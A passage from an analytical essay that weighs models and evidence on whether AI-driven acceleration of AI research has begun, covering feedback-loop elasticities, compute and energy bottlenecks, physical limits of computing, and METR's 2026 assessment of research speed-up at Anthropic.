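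That figure is low because the model lets a large amount of AI output make up for a shortage of human work. Suppose that AI can write software but only people can test it on patients. In the model, enough extra software compensates for slow testing, whereas in a real hospital it may not. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but show that growth can still be explosive if AI systems take over new tasks quickly enough. They add that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach extreme growth. Their technical paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), includes a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. Since these times range from six years to many decades, crossing the threshold is a poor guide to when growth would become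 extreme.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a general method for such cases. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. In the simplest case, they add the strengths of the loops from software efficiency back to research on efficiency, and if the total is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or hardware. In Ord's equation, efficiency affects further progress directly with an elasticity of 1 − β and through AI labour with an elasticity of λ. The total is 1 + λ − β, which equals m.

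The method becomes more useful when AI systems get better and not just more numerous. Cunningham and colleagues then multiply three quantities:

- the returns ratio r;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by one point;
- the number of points that more efficient software adds to capability.

They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They put r at 1 because the efficiency of AI software and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Past data suggest that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The loop can sustain itself only if those seven points also triple research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's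 research about 15 percent more productive to meet this test.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the true figure is about 9 percent. They count 16 points of progress between a February 2025 model and Opus 4.8. In February 2025, AI tools had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as productively with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The researchers think the staff very probably overestimate their gain, and therefore conclude that AI research does not yet sustain its own acceleration. They also think the value of a point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

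If so, the average of 9 percent understates the present value. Suppose a point was worth nothing at the start of the period and its value rose steadily. The latest point would then be worth about 17 percent, above the threshold. But if the staff's true gain was only twofold, the latest point would be worth about 9 percent, well below the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends on how much Anthropic's staff exaggerate, which we can't determine from a self-reported figure.

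It depends just as much on r. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast the efficiency of AI software has grown. The table shows what each estimate would imply under their assumption that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Returns ratio r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models only) | 0.83 | 18% |
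| 3-fold (initial training; used in their calculation) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, 9 percent per point would already be enough. In a note for METR, two of the authors, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also covers only the loop through software. The loops through revenue, chips and data would add to the total, but they depend on five more elasticities, most of them poorly known.

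### Growth spurts and narrow gains

A total above 1 describes the strength of the loops at one moment, and the loops can weaken with use. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary computations whose costs add up. Suppose each accounts for half the cost of training a model, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate for a while, but even if that computation becomes free, the other half of the cost remains, so overall efficiency only doubles. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect it where AI systems can easily check whether a change has worked, such as when making a program run faster.

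An experiment by METR suggests how soon a spurt might end. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors spend about $2,500 in labour on each further 1 percent improvement, and their returns diminish much more slowly. The agents' result comes from one run on one task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general, but it is consistent with the idea that machines quickly find the easy improvements.

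Even a loop that keeps accelerating might improve only a narrow set of abilities. AI systems could become extremely good at making algorithms efficient without getting much better at medicine or politics, perhaps because data on those subjects are scarce. A would then grow explosively while the economy grew at its usual pace. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, but say it could broaden if, for example, the narrow systems discovered how AI could learn from very few examples.

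## Looking for what would slow or stop the growth

An objection to the singularity premise can cite a bottleneck or a ceiling, which affect growth differently. A bottleneck is an input to AI research that nobody can speed up along with the others, so it limits overall progress. In a chip shortage, for example, growth slows until factories catch up, and then it recovers. A ceiling is a level that growth cannot pass, such as one set by a law of thermodynamics. Growth may be rapid until shortly before it reaches the ceiling and stops. Critics have to show how much a bottleneck would slow growth or how far away a ceiling is.

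### When nine-tenths of the work takes no time

Suppose a research project has ten consecutive steps that each take a day. If AI systems learn to do nine of them instantly, the project takes one day instead of ten, and further improvement in those nine steps can't make it any faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply similar reasoning to whole economies. They assume that every task is essential, so growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. Computers now calculate about 10¹¹ times as fast as they did in the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants are just as essential and have become only modestly more efficient, because Carnot's theorem limits how much of their heat they can turn into work.

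The tenfold limit assumes that the nine other specialists now do nothing. If they can all help with the tenth step, and ten people finish it ten times as fast, the project takes a tenth of a day and the gain is a hundredfold. But if the tenth step is waiting for an experiment to finish, extra people don't help and the limit stays at ten.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a general formula for AI research. If AI systems can do a share α of the tasks in unlimited quantity, and people move to the remaining tasks, research effort can rise by at most a factor of (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. At σ = 0, doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another. The ten-step project corresponds to σ = 0.5, and Tadepalli uses 0.61.

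| Share of tasks automated | Greatest gain if σ = 0 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 130,000-fold |

The limit rises as AI systems take over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues show that if AI systems take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth can be steady and exponential, even though people are always needed for some tasks. With σ = 0.5 and a tenth of the remaining tasks automated each year, the limit on research effort rises by 23 percent a year, doubling every 3.3 years. Such a bottleneck is compatible with the premise that growth after takeoff is exponential, although most advocates of that premise expect faster growth.

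Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, to estimate how fast the human share of AI research is shrinking. He assumes that a system can do every task shorter than some length and none that are longer. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. Doubling cumulative research effort would then double the limit 3.45 times, and one doubling is enough to keep progress from slowing. Even if σ were zero, the same inputs would give 1.35 doublings.

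On these figures, the tasks that still need humans disappear fast enough, but the length of a task may be a poor guide to whether a machine can do it. Deciding which project to abandon may take a senior researcher only an hour, yet it may be the last task anyone automates.

Tadepalli's model has a second condition because automation alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks. Software must also become more efficient so that those chips can support a growing AI workforce. He estimates that efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, barely above the threshold, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When he draws all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 percent of cases, which he warns is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the processing power that AI companies need for training and experiments, the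 bottleneck critics mention most often.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers have to test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Whether adding many more AI researchers would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing. If companies then use four times as much computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If they use twice as much, it is 1, and if they change nothing, it is 0. When the elasticity is below 1 and computing stays fixed, even infinitely many researchers can speed up progress only by a limited factor.

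Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this factor with a standard formula that gives labour and computing equal weight. The table adds the speed-up from smaller increases in labour. The thousandfold column is a realistic starting point because leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's systems.

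| Elasticity | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI have cited an elasticity of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and argued that a value like this would stop a software explosion early. If it applied to AI research, progress could never reach six times its current speed. That would rule out Chan and colleagues' projection that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Their projection assumes that no such bottleneck appears.

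The limits also depend on the assumption of equal weights. At an elasticity of 0.83, the greatest speed-up is about 1,000 if computing has a weight of one-quarter, 32 if its weight is one-half, and about 4 if it is three-quarters. An author therefore needs to give the weights as well as the elasticity to show how tight the bottleneck is.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, including staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, so the companies' responses should show how easily they can substitute chips for staff.

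Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to these data:

- If research depends on raw processing power, the elasticity is 2.58. Thinking can then easily replace computing, and a software explosion on fixed hardware remains possible.
- If research depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

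The results differ because the largest models grew so quickly that experiments near the frontier became more expensive, even though the price of each operation fell.

In Whitfill and Wu's theory, an elasticity below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed hardware unless ideas get easier to find, in which case human researchers alone could cause one. If the elasticity is above 1, whether an explosion happens depends on the returns ratio r. If it is exactly 1, an explosion requires r multiplied by labour's share of the research budget to be above 1. If that share is one-third, this is the correction that divided Ho and Whitfill's estimates by three.

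Neither estimate is secure. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89. This moves it from above the threshold of 1 to below it, although they call the results "qualitatively similar". The lower estimate is also close enough to 1 that the true value could be 1. In addition, companies may have bought more computing because larger models worked better, but in the raw-computing model this growth counts as an effect of falling prices.

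The estimate of −0.10 has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of possible frontier experiments constant, so the estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices and training computing. It is therefore weak evidence of how companies trade researchers against experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much.

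### Smaller experiments and better ones

Someone who expects a software explosion can reply that researchers need experiments, not operations. Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The sceptic answers that the company will use the same algorithms to build a more capable frontier model, and that experiments will have to be run at the new level. The number of frontier experiments then depends only on how the company divides its processing power between research and training, not on how efficient its algorithms are.

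In Whitfill and Wu's model, smaller experiments would avoid this problem only if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from them, from a thousandth of the frontier's size to a millionth and beyond. If results from a model a thousand times smaller carry over to the frontier, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute of one. But in their model a constant factor of a thousand doesn't change whether an explosion happens. It raises the pace once, and afterwards the same bottleneck limits further acceleration.

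Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether small experiments predict results at larger scales. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but a small experiment may reveal little about a method that behaves differently at scale.

Forethought's best evidence against the sceptic is historical. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were indispensable, algorithms should have improved more and more slowly, but Forethought sees no sign that they did. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence against 0.7 or 0.8, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and could have made up for part of the loss.

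AI researchers could also save processing power by choosing more promising ideas, designing experiments more carefully and stopping the hopeless ones early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Their median guess was six times. But the gain from better selection is limited. If one experiment in ten now produces something useful, perfect selection would make research ten times as productive, and then there would be no useless experiments left to cut.

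Forethought also doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods are usually higher, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers can also test an idea on a tiny model, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

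Forethought therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In the table, the results for these two values differ by a factor of three with 1,000 times today's labour and by a factor of sixteen with 100,000 times. The bottleneck would then slow the later stages of an explosion much more than the beginning. Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (processing power multiplied by software efficiency) 100,000-fold within a year.

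### Chips, electricity and training time

If computing turns out to be the bottleneck, progress continues at the pace of hardware growth. In Forethought's formula, the maximum research effort is proportional to processing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI figures cited earlier. If the total stock of chips grew at the same rate, research effort could too, however scarce computing was relative to AI labour. Growth would again be exponential, at a rate that depended on how fast factories could increase chip production. For faster growth, AI systems would have to speed up the building of factories.

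Growth at this pace needs a great deal of electricity. At 2.5-fold a year, processing power rises a thousandfold in seven and a half years. If chip efficiency doubles every two years, it rises about 14-fold over the same period, so the chips need 73 times as much electricity. A data centre that started at one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would end up needing 73 reactors. If all AI chips used 1 percent of the world's electricity at the start, they would end up using the equivalent of 73 percent of the original supply. Power companies might meet the demand from the first few doublings by building more plants, but a takeoff that doubled the number of chips every month would run short of electricity in its first year.

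Training time is a separate constraint, even for a company with plenty of chips. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. At that pace, a company that trains every model from scratch, and needs each model to design the next, gets through at most four generations a year, however fast its AI researchers work. It can avoid some of the waiting by improving an existing model after its main training. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would also cut a three-month run to nine days, but the run would still take three months if the company used the gain to train a larger model. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how much these methods can shorten the wait.

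Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Training on problems with checkable answers can partly make up for the shortage. AI research has many such problems, but biology has fewer because checking an answer often takes a laboratory.

### The physical limits of a computer

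Unlike these shortages, physical limits are permanent. The nearest ones restrict how small a silicon transistor can be. In the most advanced chips, including those labelled "2-nanometre", the gate that switches a transistor on and off is still more than ten nanometres long, or about fifty silicon atoms. If the gate were much shorter, electrons would tunnel through the barrier and the transistor would leak current when off. Even if engineers could shrink every dimension tenfold, only a hundred times as many transistors would fit on a chip, which is less than seven doublings.

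Engineers can also stack transistors in layers, but heat from the inner layers then has to escape through the outer ones. Heat already restricts chip design. Until about 2005, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so each generation of chips could run faster without getting hotter. Since then, processors have gained most of their speed by doing more operations at once.

Another technology might replace silicon, as Kurzweil expects, but any computer that discards information must release a minimum amount of heat, a limit the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. An ordinary adding circuit that outputs 5, for example, keeps no record of whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Erasing a bit reduces two possible states to one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the computer loses. The minimum heat per erased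 bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

A computer could in principle avoid Landauer's limit by never erasing information. Such a reversible computer can run every step backwards, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. Cooling an ordinary computer lowers this limit, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

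Seth Lloyd, another physicist, calculated in 2000 how fast any computer of a given mass could work, reversible or not. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and the limit is proportional to the system's energy. Lloyd applied this limit to all the energy in one kilogram of matter, given by E = mc², and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A machine running at this speed would resemble a nuclear explosion, so the figure is an upper bound and not a design. Even Bostrom's planet-mass computer would be far slower.

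### Counting the doublings left

Nvidia's H100 chip, which came out in 2022, is about 24 doublings of efficiency away from Landauer's limit. Nvidia's specifications give about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers at up to 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. An operation that turns two 16-bit numbers into one loses 16 bits if the computer keeps no copy of the inputs, so it has to release at least 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The H100 uses about 15 million times as much. The 24 doublings needed to close that gap would take 48 years if efficiency doubled every two years, and 12 years if it doubled every six months.

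This calculation is optimistic because an ordinary circuit also erases many intermediate results, and a switch needs a signal much stronger than the surrounding thermal noise to work reliably. The table shows the effect of erasing a thousand bits per operation, and of also using a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy for each erasure.

| Assumption | Improvement left | Doublings left | Years at one doubling every two years | Years at one doubling every six months |
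|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits erased per operation | 15 million-fold | 24 | 48 | 12 |
| 1,000 bits erased | 240,000-fold | 18 | 36 | 9 |
| 1,000 bits erased, at 100 times the minimum energy | 2,400-fold | 11 | 22 | 5.5 |

Newer chips are more efficient than the H100, and each doubling of efficiency since 2022 reduces the number of doublings remaining by one. The uncertainty about the circuits matters more, because it changes that number by 13.

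Landauer's limit applies to operations per joule, so total processing power can keep growing after efficiency stops improving if the energy supply grows. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 50,000 times as much power as the world's average electricity consumption, enough for almost 16 doublings beyond that level. Waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable before computing used all that sunlight, so the later doublings would have to happen in space.

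Expansion beyond the solar system cannot sustain exponential growth, even in a galaxy with 200 billion stars. Ord notes that this growth is slow and cubic, because the volume of a civilization that spreads at a constant speed increases with the cube of time. If it has been expanding for a thousand years, the next eightfold increase in volume takes another thousand years, the one after that two thousand, and the next four thousand.

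### When a ceiling is too far away to matter

Exponential growth in processing power must therefore end, but many arguments require only a small part of it. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, and even the strictest row of the table allows eleven from the H100's level. The other rows allow many more. Landauer's limit is therefore a weak objection to such arguments, and a critic would do better to ask whether there will be enough chips and electricity.

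Efficiency alone cannot supply a trillionfold rise, or 40 doublings, in any row of the table. An argument that depends on such a rise must explicitly assume much more energy, reversible computers or both.

An argument that assumes endless growth fails under any of these limits. If processing power doubled every six months for a century after takeoff, it would double 200 times and grow by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. A computer that began as a single H100 would then need half the mass of the Earth, even if all of that mass computed at Lloyd's bound.

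A shorter doubling time brings growth to its ceiling sooner but doesn't change how much growth is possible. The 24 doublings in the generous calculation take 48 years at the pace of Moore's law, or two years if efficiency doubles every month. An author who assumes very fast growth should therefore expect it to be short, and one who assumes fast and long growth has to check the total number of doublings most carefully.

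Capability may stop growing much earlier than processing power. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, a lack of training data on some subjects, and defects in the AI system that starts the process. He objects to describing the result of an intelligence explosion as all-knowing or perfectly rational, because growth could level off far below that, and at different levels in different explosions. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and would lose some unbalanced games. Nobody knows how many doublings separate today's systems from these ceilings.

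## Checking whether a takeoff has begun

A takeoff has begun if AI systems have made AI progress faster than before by doing part of the research. To check this, researchers have to compare a company's actual pace with the pace it would reach with the same money, chips and staff but no help from its own AI systems. They have to estimate the second pace because they can't observe it.

A rising growth rate alone is poor evidence of a takeoff, because it can have ordinary causes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in the first months of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total would have grown faster even if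 both companies' growth rates had stayed the same.

People also disagree about how much feedback counts as recursive self-improvement. METR notes that some writers use the term as soon as AI helps with AI research at all. Others wait until the feedback makes growth super-exponential, or until AI systems do the research without people. The takeoff point as defined here lies between these standards. The feedback has to change the pace of progress, but it need not sustain itself, and people may still take part.

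### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a test for the stricter standard of self-sustaining feedback. It resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is above 1 when each infected person infects more than one other. For AI research the number is

R = χa/σ

Here a is the potential gain in research productivity from a small rise in AI capability, χ is the share of this gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes after the same rise. Small improvements lead to larger ones in later development cycles when R is above 1, and their effects die away when it is below 1.

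Suppose one more point of AI capability could make a company's research 12 percent more productive, but a quarter of that gain is lost because engineers cannot review all the code the AI writes. The remaining gain is 9 percent. If the same point also makes further progress 10 percent harder, R is 0.9. The company then improves its review process and loses only a tenth of the gain, which leaves 10.8 percent and raises R to 1.08. Amplification can therefore start without any increase in the model's capability.

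In Ord's equation with constant processing power, R equals the returns ratio r if the whole gain survives and takes effect at once. Burtsev adds the losses and the delay. The delay limits how fast amplification can become visible. If an improvement takes six months to return as better research and R is 1.1, a small head start takes at least about three and a half years to double, however many chips and researchers the company has.

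In this model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress but leave R unchanged, because gains and difficulties both arrive faster. Burtsev illustrates the difference with scenarios in which current research methods have a fixed limit. He places AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across most tasks) halfway to that limit and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. His formula gives the peak values of R in the table.

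| Feedback | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74 |
| Moderate | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Weak feedback brings superintelligence 22 years closer, although R never gets near 1. With moderate feedback, R rises slightly above 1 but falls back before AGI arrives, because the remaining problems get harder. A company with no feedback could reach AGI in 12 years by doubling its research effort, slightly sooner than in the moderate case. Someone who saw only the capability curve up to AGI could easily confuse these two cases.

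Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly. His model also shows why data from a single company may not be enough to tell whether a takeoff has begun. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements, the pair has an R of 1.1.

### Task horizons and the Epoch index

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred software tasks and reports a horizon for 80 percent success as well as the usual one for 50 percent. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task, records how long human experts need, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

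Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time of these horizons at about four months, down from seven. Its examples are Claude Opus 3, with a horizon of four minutes in March 2024; a model with a horizon of an hour and a half a year later; and Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours a year after that. The horizon rose about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to show a slowdown, but they don't show that the doubling time is still falling.

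The latest reading is a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found on 6 October 2026 that METR's tracker had not been updated since 8 May. Estimates of shorter horizons are also uncertain. Metavert lists 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that range covers almost eight months of progress.

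An online essay also called *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, to which companies had begun to devote a rapidly rising share of their computing. The author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share was too large to keep rising so fast. If this explanation is right, moving resources to a productive method could have sped up the growth in time horizons without AI systems doing any of the research.

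The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such upper limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. It has kept roughly that pace, rising about 16 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026.

Both measures therefore sped up in 2024, when AI systems did little AI research. Claude, for example, wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code before February 2025. The index has not clearly sped up again since AI systems began to write most of that code. This is the best public evidence against a takeoff, but the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and the best models inside the companies may be months ahead.

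### What Anthropic has measured

Companies can see more of the process than outsiders can, and Anthropic has published several measures of how much of its work Claude does. The table's rows come from *When AI builds itself*, except the last, which comes from a post Anthropic published in September 2026.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | A few percent before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, however trivial |
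| Code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in spring 2026 | Almost certainly overstates productivity, as Anthropic says |
| Speed-up of a small training program | 3-fold in May 2025 | 52-fold in April 2026 | People set the goal and the score in advance |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 | Claude judges the success |
| Better next step than a human researcher's | 51% of cases in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | Only moments when the human had gone off course |
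| Research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |

The results for the next step depend heavily on which cases are chosen. Anthropic picked 129 moments in which a researcher had taken a detour. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

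All these numbers rise steeply, but they measure how much of the work AI does, which may differ greatly from how much faster the company progresses. If Claude writes ten times as much code but engineers can review only twice as much, Claude's share of the code rises while most of the extra code waits for review. Anthropic reports that human review did become a bottleneck.

Staff surveys address pace more directly, but they are less reliable. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median estimate in a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) found in its review of an Anthropic risk report that a similar survey provided little evidence, partly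 because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less firm. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher overall figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was compatible with a large acceleration, although a reader could easily have taken it as denying one.

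### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from a METR team that worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. It examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment for the work.

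The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The blogger thezvi quotes the main measurement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

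METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, the company would progress at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it about two-thirds faster. If the pace has risen only 1.3-fold and AI supplies half the increase, AI makes the company just 13 percent faster. The first result would count as a takeoff under almost any reading of "change its pace", but the second could be too small to distinguish from noise.

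The estimate also depends on which models are counted. It includes unreleased systems that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, finished training between July and October 2026. Before METR added the newest systems, a document that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model gave a factor of 1.7. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

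Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further limits that METR acknowledged. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast. If progress in those years was a quarter below normal, a speed-up factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.4 when measured against the normal pace.

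In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with the newest model. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the reports were accurate, research as a whole could still be only twice as fast, as it would be if slightly more than half of the process ran 12 times as fast and the rest ran at its old speed.

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR's team had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the details would help others go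 faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

### Research tasks outside the benchmarks

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks that benchmark results give a false picture of AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Unlike benchmark tasks, which a computer can grade, real work is often messy and has unclear goals. He finds that the length of real OpenAI research tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, and that the gap was widening.

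Other OpenAI figures support part of this. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a 2026 article in Help Net Security, reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A benchmark that records only success or failure would not count these interventions.

Naam's data are good evidence against the claim that AI systems already do long research projects alone, but weaker evidence against a takeoff. Staff at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, and an assistant that handles only short tasks can still double a team's pace if the team has many of them. In Burtsev's terms, χ can be high while people are still involved, as long as they check and use the AI's work efficiently. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released enough detail.

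Trials of open-ended research give mixed results. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents looked for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

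Agents did worse in an independent test. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave them questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but they suggest that the work is much easier when there is a fixed score.

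### How the same numbers support opposite conclusions

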